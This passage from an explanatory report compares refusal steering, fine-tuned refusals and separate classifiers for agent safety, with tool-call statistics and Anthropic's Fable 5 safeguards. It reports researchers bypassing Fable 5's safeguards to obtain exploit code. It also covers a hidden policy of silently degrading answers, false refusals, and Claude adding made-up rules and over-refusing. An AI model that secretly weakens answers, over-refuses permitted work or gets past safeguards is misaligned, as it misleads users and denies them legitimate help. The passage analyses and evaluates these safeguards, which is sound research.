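Gupta and colleagues also steered the models without a gate, adding the refusal direction on every request. Each cell in the table gives the figure without steering, then the figure at the largest strength they tried that left at least three quarters of the outputs coherent.

| Model | Harmful requests with any call | Harmful requests with an unsafe call | Unsafe share of those calls | Benign requests with a call |
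|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 61%, 32% | 54%, 24% | 88%, 76% | 66%, 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 39%, 2% | 27%, 1% | 70%, 25% | 51%, 5% |
| Command-R-7B | 12%, 4% | 12%, 4% | 96%, 88% | 42%, 40% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 15%, 4% | 12%, 4% | 77%, 78% | 39%, 7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 77%, 3% | 52%, 2% | 67%, 80% | 93%, 12% |

In Mistral, Gemma and Llama, steering removed 82% to 90% of benign tool calls. Looking only at unsafe calls would make steering seem very effective in Llama.

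The rate of unsafe calls is the product of two quantities:

$$U = C \times S$$

Here $C$ is the share of harmful requests on which the model makes any call, and $S$ is the share of those calls that are unsafe. For Llama, $U$ was 0.77 × 0.67 = 0.52 before steering and 0.03 × 0.80 = 0.02 afterwards. The whole improvement came from the drop in $C$, since the remaining calls were slightly more likely to be unsafe. Software that randomly disabled the tools on 96% of requests would lower $U$ about as much, and it would block useful calls at the same rate. Steering did only a little better, cutting Llama's calls by 96% on harmful requests and 87% on benign ones.

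The number of benign calls that remain after steering is a better guide to whether it is selective than $S$ is. Gupta and colleagues conclude that an intervention should lower $S$ instead of $C$, but making no call is often the right response to a harmful request, and a perfect safeguard might leave no calls from which to compute $S$. In Command-R, steering cut unsafe calls by about two thirds and left benign calls nearly unchanged, even though 88% of the remaining calls on harmful requests were unsafe. It also raised refusals of benign requests from 3% to 18%. In Mistral, a strength of 5 instead of 11 lowered unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without reducing benign ones.

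These results may also understate what a better vector could do. In every model, Gupta and colleagues chose the layer where harmful and benign prompts differed most, which was 81% to 84% of the way through the model. Arditi and colleagues' selection rule would have excluded these layers because it omits the last fifth. Only Command-R's direction passed their test of leaving ordinary predictions nearly unchanged, and removing the direction from Qwen and Gemma made them refuse more harmful requests rather than fewer. Gupta and colleagues suggest steering only when an unsafe call is likely, but they haven't yet tested this.

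Differences in $C$ can also make one model look better aligned than another. With a neutral system prompt, the six models in Cartagena and Teixeira's study avoided forbidden calls in 21% to 80% of runs, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 far ahead. Among runs with at least one call, the range of avoidance rates narrowed to 11% to 24%. Claude led mainly because it made no calls in 74% of its runs.

### Recording what a steered agent does

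A sound test of a steered cyber agent would give it hazardous tasks and closely matched permitted ones, with steering off and on. It would record every unsafe tool call, every completed permitted call, and the step at which the agent refused, if it did. In an invented example, each agent receives 100 tasks of each kind and refuses 80 of the hazardous ones at some point.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
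|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous tasks refused | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Refused before any unsafe call | 78 | 30 | 80 |
| Hazardous tasks with an unsafe call | 20 | 65 | 2 |
| Permitted tasks completed | 85 | 85 | 12 |

Agent B usually refuses too late, and Agent C does hardly any useful work, but a refusal rate alone would rank all three agents equally. This can happen with existing tests. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) used the scorer that comes with *AgentHarm*, a collection of harmful tasks for agents, and describes it as counting a whole run as refused if any message in it is a refusal.

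*When Refusals Fail* (2025) found that some agents refused harmful tasks immediately after reading them, while others refused only after several steps, which may have included gathering information. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) uses a judge model to train agents to refuse harmful tasks immediately. That suits openly malicious requests, but it conflicts with Jones and colleagues' proposal that agents should inspect an ambiguous target first. Testers should therefore compare when an agent refuses with when it makes its first unsafe call, rather than penalise every refusal after the first step.

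Counts of unsafe calls should include attempts that other software blocks. In Cartagena and Teixeira's study, blocking forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal data but had no detectable effect on how often models attempted such calls. A tester who counted only completed calls would credit steering with reductions caused by the blocking software. Counts of written refusals should also account for turns in which an agent acts without writing anything. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) keeps such turns in the total when it calculates the share of harmful requests that a model refuses in writing.

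Gupta and colleagues counted a benign task as completed if the model made any tool call. A longer test should check the final result, since steering could also make an agent call the wrong tool or stop halfway.

Testers also have to check the gate over whole tasks. *RealControlBench* (2026) notes that a harmful task can contain harmless inspection steps and that a benign task can lead to an unsafe operation. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) therefore runs a probe before each action of a command-line agent and steers only if the probe predicts harm. Repeated checks create more chances for false alarms. If a gate wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, the chance that it interrupts a harmless task of 50 steps at least once is

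$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

A false-alarm rate that looks low per step can keep an agent from finishing more than a third of its legitimate tasks, so testers need to report false alarms per task as well.

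## Comparison with fine-tuned refusals and deployed safeguards

Steering has to compete with two safeguards that developers already use, fine-tuned refusals and separate classifiers.

### How developers train refusals

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects requests and supplies a target answer for each, which is a refusal if the request is hazardous and a helpful answer otherwise. Training changes the weights so that the target answers become more probable. If the target answer to request $x$ consists of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is

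$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

If a target response begins with "Sorry" and the model gives that word a probability of 0.2, the word adds about 1.6 to the loss. After training raises the probability to 0.9, the word adds only about 0.1.

This loss doesn't include the answer that the developer wants to avoid. Preference training does, by pairing a preferred answer $y^+$ with a rejected one $y^-$ for the same request. One such method, odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), adds a penalty to the supervised loss on the preferred answer:

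$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \beta \ln \sigma\!\left(\ln \frac{\text{odds}(y^+)}{\text{odds}(y^-)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)}$$

Here $P(y)$ is an average probability per token, so a long answer doesn't count as improbable just because it is long, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. If $P$ is 0.2 for the refusal and 0.5 for the harmful answer, their odds are 0.25 and 1, and the penalty before weighting is 1.6. If training swaps the two probabilities, the penalty drops to 0.2.

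A developer can also train the model to reason about whether a request is safe before answering it. Each training answer begins with this reasoning, which can apply a written policy, and ends with the refusal or the help. The model learns to write similar reasoning for new requests, and the extra text makes every answer slower and more expensive.

With all three methods, as with a probe, the examples determine where the model draws the line.

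### A constant steering vector as a change to the weights

Adding the same vector to every token at one layer is equivalent to a small edit of the weights. A standard feed-forward block computes

$$\text{FFN}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\phi(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

where $\phi$ is a non-linear function and $b_{\text{out}}$ is a constant vector called a bias. The residual stream after the block is $x + \text{FFN}(x)$. If a developer replaces $b_{\text{out}}$ with $b_{\text{out}} + \lambda r$, the stream becomes $x + \text{FFN}(x) + \lambda r$, which is exactly what steering with $\lambda r$ produces at that point.

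With the refusal vector (3, 4) from the earlier example and a strength of 0.3, steering adds (0.9, 1.2). If the block's bias is (0.5, −0.2), changing it to (1.4, 1.0) moves the hazardous request's activation from (2, 0) to (2.9, 1.2) and raises its refusal score from 1.2 to 2.7, the same as in the steering example. Some models, including Llama, have no bias here, but a developer can add one. In a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers, the edit affects 4,096 of the model's billions of parameters.

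The equivalence holds only if the vector and its strength are the same for every request and every token. A bias can't exactly reproduce steering that starts at the last token of the prompt. It can't reproduce a gate either, but a developer could approximate one with a single extra unit in a feed-forward block. The unit computes $w \cdot x + b$, outputs zero if the result is negative, and otherwise adds a multiple of $r$ to the stream. With the weights from the earlier probe example, it would add $3r$ to the token that scored 3 and nothing to the token that scored −1.

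AlphaSteer's matrix has a similar structure. It maps every malicious activation to the same refusal vector, so it works out as that vector multiplied by a single linear score. In the two-number example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1.5 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

so the software adds $r$ multiplied by half the activation's second number. The row (0, 0.5) acts as a linear probe without a threshold.

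Fine-tuning could therefore learn something like gated steering, and a developer could write gated steering into the weights, but the two methods differ in practice. A developer computes a difference-in-means vector by subtracting one average activation from another, and then has to test how it affects refusals. Without a gate, the vector is the same for every request. Fine-tuning adjusts many weights to produce the desired answers, and the effect of these adjustments can vary with the request. An operator can switch steering off for one verified user, which is harder when the change is spread across the weights. If the developer writes a vector into the bias, downloaded copies of the model would include it, but anyone with a copy could easily reverse the edit.

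### Three training methods compared

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with reasoning, and ORPO on the same three base models, which had 8 or 9 billion parameters, then steered the resulting models. For both supervised versions, they used 16,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca and 4,000 safety-related prompts from BeaverTails.

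The models were tested on 2,000 adversarially worded harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and 250 benign prompts from XSTest. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the false refusal rate.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5%, 6.0% | 59.1%, 0.4% | 51.2%, 17.2% |
| Supervised | 47.8%, 59.6% | 44.2%, 36.0% | 35.3%, 62.4% |
| Supervised with reasoning | 45.3%, 42.8% | 38.6%, 0.8% | 36.6%, 24.0% |
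| ORPO | 21.8%, 34.4% | 3.4%, 31.6% | 18.8%, 32.0% |

Plain supervised training lowered attack success by only 8 to 16 percentage points and raised false refusals by 36 to 54 points, even though four fifths of the training prompts were harmless. Those harmless prompts were Alpaca instructions, which rarely sound dangerous, so the models probably learned to refuse anything that sounded dangerous. Gates calibrated on everyday instructions have the same weakness.

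ORPO gave the best protection, but models trained with it still refused about a third of the benign prompts. Reasoning nearly eliminated false refusals in Gemma, but the model still answered 38.6% of the adversarial prompts. In one example, Llama reasoned that an adversarially worded request was safe and then complied. Reasoning helped much more on StrongREJECT, which mixes plain and adversarial wording, where it cut attack success to 4–8%.

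The comparison is less controlled than Nguyen and colleagues suggest. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so they used a different set of 11,179 prompts for it, and some of its advantage may come from the data. They also cite work by Janiak and colleagues in which safety training with ORPO generalised worst of the methods compared.

The results also provide little evidence about the refusals that large developers train into their models. In Sheng and colleagues' tests of AlphaSteer, the publicly released chat versions of similar models answered 91% of the safe XSTest questions before any steering. Developers had trained those versions on far more than 20,000 examples. A steering method that beat Nguyen and colleagues' supervised models might still do worse than a developer's finished model.

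### How training changes the effect of steering

Nguyen and colleagues computed a difference-in-means refusal direction for each trained model. In all three model families, the directions from supervised training and ORPO were closer to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning. An operator who fine-tunes a model again should therefore recompute its steering vector and repeat the tests.

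To find out which layers matter for refusing, they used activation patching. The researcher runs the model on a harmful prompt, replaces the activation at one layer with the activation from a harmless prompt, and measures how far the model moves from refusing towards complying. If $L$ is the score of the most likely refusal token minus that of the most likely compliance token, the effect of a layer is

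$$\Delta = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}{L_{\text{harmless}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}$$

For example, if $L$ is 4 on the harmful prompt, −4 on the harmless one and 2 after the replacement, $\Delta$ is (−2)/(−8), or 0.25. A value of 1 would mean that the replacement alone made the model respond as it does to the harmless prompt.

The effects peaked in late layers, which Nguyen and colleagues associate with carrying out the refusal. The refusal direction was often largest in somewhat earlier layers, which they associate with recognising harm. When they steered the five strongest layers of each kind, the recognition layers were more effective. In the Gemma model trained with reasoning, steering at layers 22 to 26 lowered attack success by 18.8 points, compared with 5.8 points at the later layers. This agrees with evidence from other studies that steering works poorly at the end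 of the network.

How much steering added depended on the model as well as the training:

- In the supervised Gemma model, steering lowered attack success by 8 points at the recognition layers. Training with ORPO instead lowered it by 41 points.
- In the supervised Qwen model, steering at the recognition layers lowered attack success by 28.2 points, more than the 16.5 points gained by switching to ORPO. But steering Qwen at these layers also made its accuracy on MMLU collapse.
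- In all the Llama models, steering damaged general ability at low strengths. The supervised model's accuracy on 200 MMLU questions fell from 35.5% to 16.5% at a strength of 5 and to zero at 10.

An MMLU score well below 25% means the model has stopped giving usable answers, because random guessing would score higher. A safety classifier can mark garbled text as safe, so part of the drop in successful attacks on Qwen may come from garbled output. Gemma's MMLU scores stayed nearly constant, which makes its smaller improvement more trustworthy.

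Steering could also correct some errors that fine-tuning had introduced. When Nguyen and colleagues steered the ORPO-trained Gemma model away from refusal, its false refusals on XSTest dropped from 31.2% to 20.4%. They describe the accompanying increase in attack success as marginal, but they measured it on only 250 prompts. Goyal and Daumé saw larger losses of safety when they tried to reduce false refusals this way.

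Steering individual attention heads barely reduced attack success in the supervised Gemma model, increased false refusals in the one trained with ORPO, and made Llama repeat itself. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the other heads in the supervised Gemma model compensated for the change, because they all had similar effects on refusal.

None of the methods the researchers tried could at once keep refusal from depending on a few components, preserve general ability under steering, and allow small targeted corrections. They call this an "alignment trilemma", but they tested only three training methods on three small models, which can't establish that developers must always choose between these properties. Small differences in the results also call for caution, because 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refused to answered when the researchers ran the same ORPO-trained Gemma model twice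 with the same settings.

Shah and colleagues also reproduced much of a training method's effect by steering Qwen3-8B, though they needed the trained model to find the steering direction.

### Choosing between safeguards

The table compares these approaches with circuit breaking and separate classifiers. The comparison is rough because the evidence comes from different models and tests.

| | Fine-tuned refusal | Gated steering | Circuit breaking | Separate classifier |
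|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Thousands of requests with target answers | Hundreds or thousands of labelled prompts | Harmful answers and text to preserve | Written rules and labelled or synthetic examples |
| Computation | Training the model | Often under an hour to set up | Under an hour of training for small models | Training the classifier, plus a cost for each request |
| Selectivity near the dual-use boundary | Varies widely with examples and method | 10% to 20% of close harmless neighbours refused in small models | Little direct evidence | Often poor when tuned for caution |
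| Robustness to adversarial wording | Varies widely | Good in some tests, uneven between models | Strong in its developers' tests, weaker in a later one | Strong in its developers' tests, but not complete |
| Speed of change | Retrain and retest the model | Change a setting, or recompute the vector | Retrain the adapters | Retrain only the classifier |
| Access needed | Weights | Activations during each request | Weights | Text |
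| Once weights are public | Further training can remove it quickly | Works only if the user runs it | Even unrelated training can remove it | Works only if the user runs it |

Gated steering is useful when an operator needs to change a refusal quickly or lift it for certain users. A separate classifier offers the same flexibility without access to activations, so it is the closest alternative to steering in a commercial service.

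An operator could also combine these safeguards, for example by using a gate to add a refusal vector on requests that a fine-tuned model fails to refuse, and a classifier to check the result. The operator could then use Mahato's accounting to measure how much an added safeguard contributes.

### Fable 5's classifiers and fallback

Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5 rely mainly on separate classifiers. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains this difference by what the model could do without safeguards. The model scored far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploit development, and Anthropic concluded that it could significantly help well-resourced groups with chemical or biological weapons.

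*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests and analyses patterns of misuse afterwards. Classifiers add a check during each exchange. Opus 4.8 handled flagged cyber requests, so Fable 5 performed about as well as that model on cyber tests. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the safeguards were active in fewer than 5% of sessions on average at launch.

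The response depends on the product. In the web, desktop and mobile apps, an Opus model answers and a notice identifies it. In the standard API, the system blocks the request by default and returns a refusal category, though developers can opt in to an automatic fallback. Two testers could send Fable 5 the same request and one could record an answer while the other records a refusal, so a published refusal rate should state which product the testers used.

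Falling back to a weaker model makes false alarms less harmful, because legitimate users get a weaker answer instead of none. The operator can therefore flag more requests. But this protects against misuse only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability, so the operator has to reassess both models.

### Changes from June to November 2026

Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

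Anthropic says that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more benign requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, less than three weeks after the suspension. This shows that a provider can change a separate classifier quickly, but that fixing one bypass can make a safeguard less selective.

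Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier more slowly. It says it spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules to list benign uses in detail, asking experts inside and outside the company for feedback, making new training data from the rules, and retraining the classifier. The August update let Fable 5 answer more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and clinical work, but requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

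Later versions intervened less often. For Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic announced 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and said some users could see roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The biology figure matches the one from August, so it may describe the same improvement. In November, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported about 55% fewer blocks in early testing of Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, with cyber blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%.

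If the August reduction carried over to Fable 5.1 and Anthropic measured comparable traffic each time, biology fallbacks would be down to 0.15 × 0.60, or 9%, of their level at launch. That would be a large gain for ordinary users. But blocks fall whether a classifier becomes more precise or more lenient, so the drop can't confirm Anthropic's claim that the 5.2 safeguards are as robust as those in 5.1. In its system card for the 5.1 models, Anthropic also reports that they matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its cyber tests, so a missed hazardous request could give an attacker at least as much help as before.

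Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research, penetration testing and exploit generation. It sends biology requests to Opus 5 and cyber requests to Opus 4.8. Organisations that need more can apply for access to Mythos through separate verification programmes for cyber and the life sciences. Anthropic has therefore reduced false alarms for the public in these domains mostly on questions well away from the boundary, and it relies on identity checks for professionals whose requests are close to it.

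Anthropic also uses a representation-level safeguard in Claude Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* explains that a probe reads the model's activations on every request and passes suspicious exchanges to a second model for judgement. Cunningham and colleagues tested the same two-stage design for weapons-related requests. The check covers files, search results and connected tools as well as the user's words, and it allows everyday defensive work such as scanning source code for vulnerabilities. Like gated steering, the system uses activations to detect risky requests, but it sends flagged requests to Opus 4.8 instead of applying a refusal vector.

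### Steering vectors among hidden limits

Anthropic did announce the use of steering vectors for another purpose. The original system card for Fable 5 described limits on requests about frontier model development, such as building the infrastructure to train a large language model. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the wording. Anthropic would make the model less effective on these requests through methods "such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", the last of which trains only a small number of weights. Fable 5 would not pass the requests to another model or tell the user about the limits. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

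This arrangement did not cover biology and cyber requests, since their safeguards used visible fallbacks. Anthropic also did not say that it used the vectors to induce refusal. The model would still answer, but less helpfully. The list of methods did not show how much Anthropic relied on each one, so the episode provides no evidence of how well steering produces refusals in a deployed model.

Researchers and developers objected at once, and Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make the limits visible. Under the new behaviour, recorded in a changelog that Anthropic added on 11 June, these requests trigger a fallback to an Opus model, as the others do. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reported that Edwin Arbus, a product and community manager at Anthropic, later called the failure to inform users a mistake.

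### Whether users should know about an intervention

Anthropic justified the limits, visible or hidden, by saying that its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, and that the people most willing to break those terms would ignore a written rule. It also said it worried about speeding up developers who might lack comparable safeguards.

Keeping a safeguard secret also makes it harder to evade, because an attacker who sees a notice can keep changing the request until the notice disappears. If attackers can't tell whether the safeguard is active, the operator may be able to apply it to fewer requests. The figures for Fable 5 are compatible with this, since the hidden limits would have affected 0.03% of traffic and the visible safeguards were active in up to 5% of sessions. But the percentages use different units and cover different topics, so they don't show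 that secrecy made the narrower limit possible.

The main objection, Fortune reported, was that people expect a tool to do what they ask or tell them that it won't. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with its developer's goals. A user who gets a poor answer from such a model can't tell whether the question was hard, the model made a mistake, or a safeguard intervened.

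In biology and cybersecurity, hidden degradation could also be dangerous. A vaccine researcher might follow a faulty procedure, or a defender might install a patch that doesn't fix the flaw. If the model had refused, they would at least know to look for help elsewhere. Methods that suppress hazardous knowledge by making the model answer wrongly have the same problem. Hidden degradation also makes false refusals almost impossible for outsiders to measure, because phrase matching and many judge models would count a deliberately weakened answer as ordinary help.

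Suspicion lasted long after Anthropic reversed the policy. In November, users accused Claude of sabotaging AI research, and one startup founder built a tool to keep his work away from it, according to Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*. Arbus denied that Anthropic had trained Claude to sabotage work. He acknowledged that Anthropic had degraded answers about AI research for two days in June, but denied that it was still doing so. He attributed the complaints partly to Claude being too cautious and sticking too closely to rules it made up earlier in a long task. Anthropic had seen the same behaviour in Opus 5.5 and in its own internal work.

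Some of the evidence against Claude was weak because users had confronted the chatbot about its mistakes and treated its apologies as confessions. Drew Breunig, another startup founder, pointed out that a chatbot will nearly always apologise, even when it made the right choice. But he also thought that Anthropic had lost the trust of people working at the frontier of AI. The company had used a hidden limit once, which made it harder to convince users that later errors were accidental.

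Gated steering makes it easy to notify the user, because the software can display a message whenever the gate opens. Constant steering and changes to the weights have no comparable event to trigger a message. According to Soha, Anthropic changed Fable 5.2's training to limit its ability to do AI research. A developer can disclose such a change in general terms, but the software can't show a user whether it affected a particular answer.
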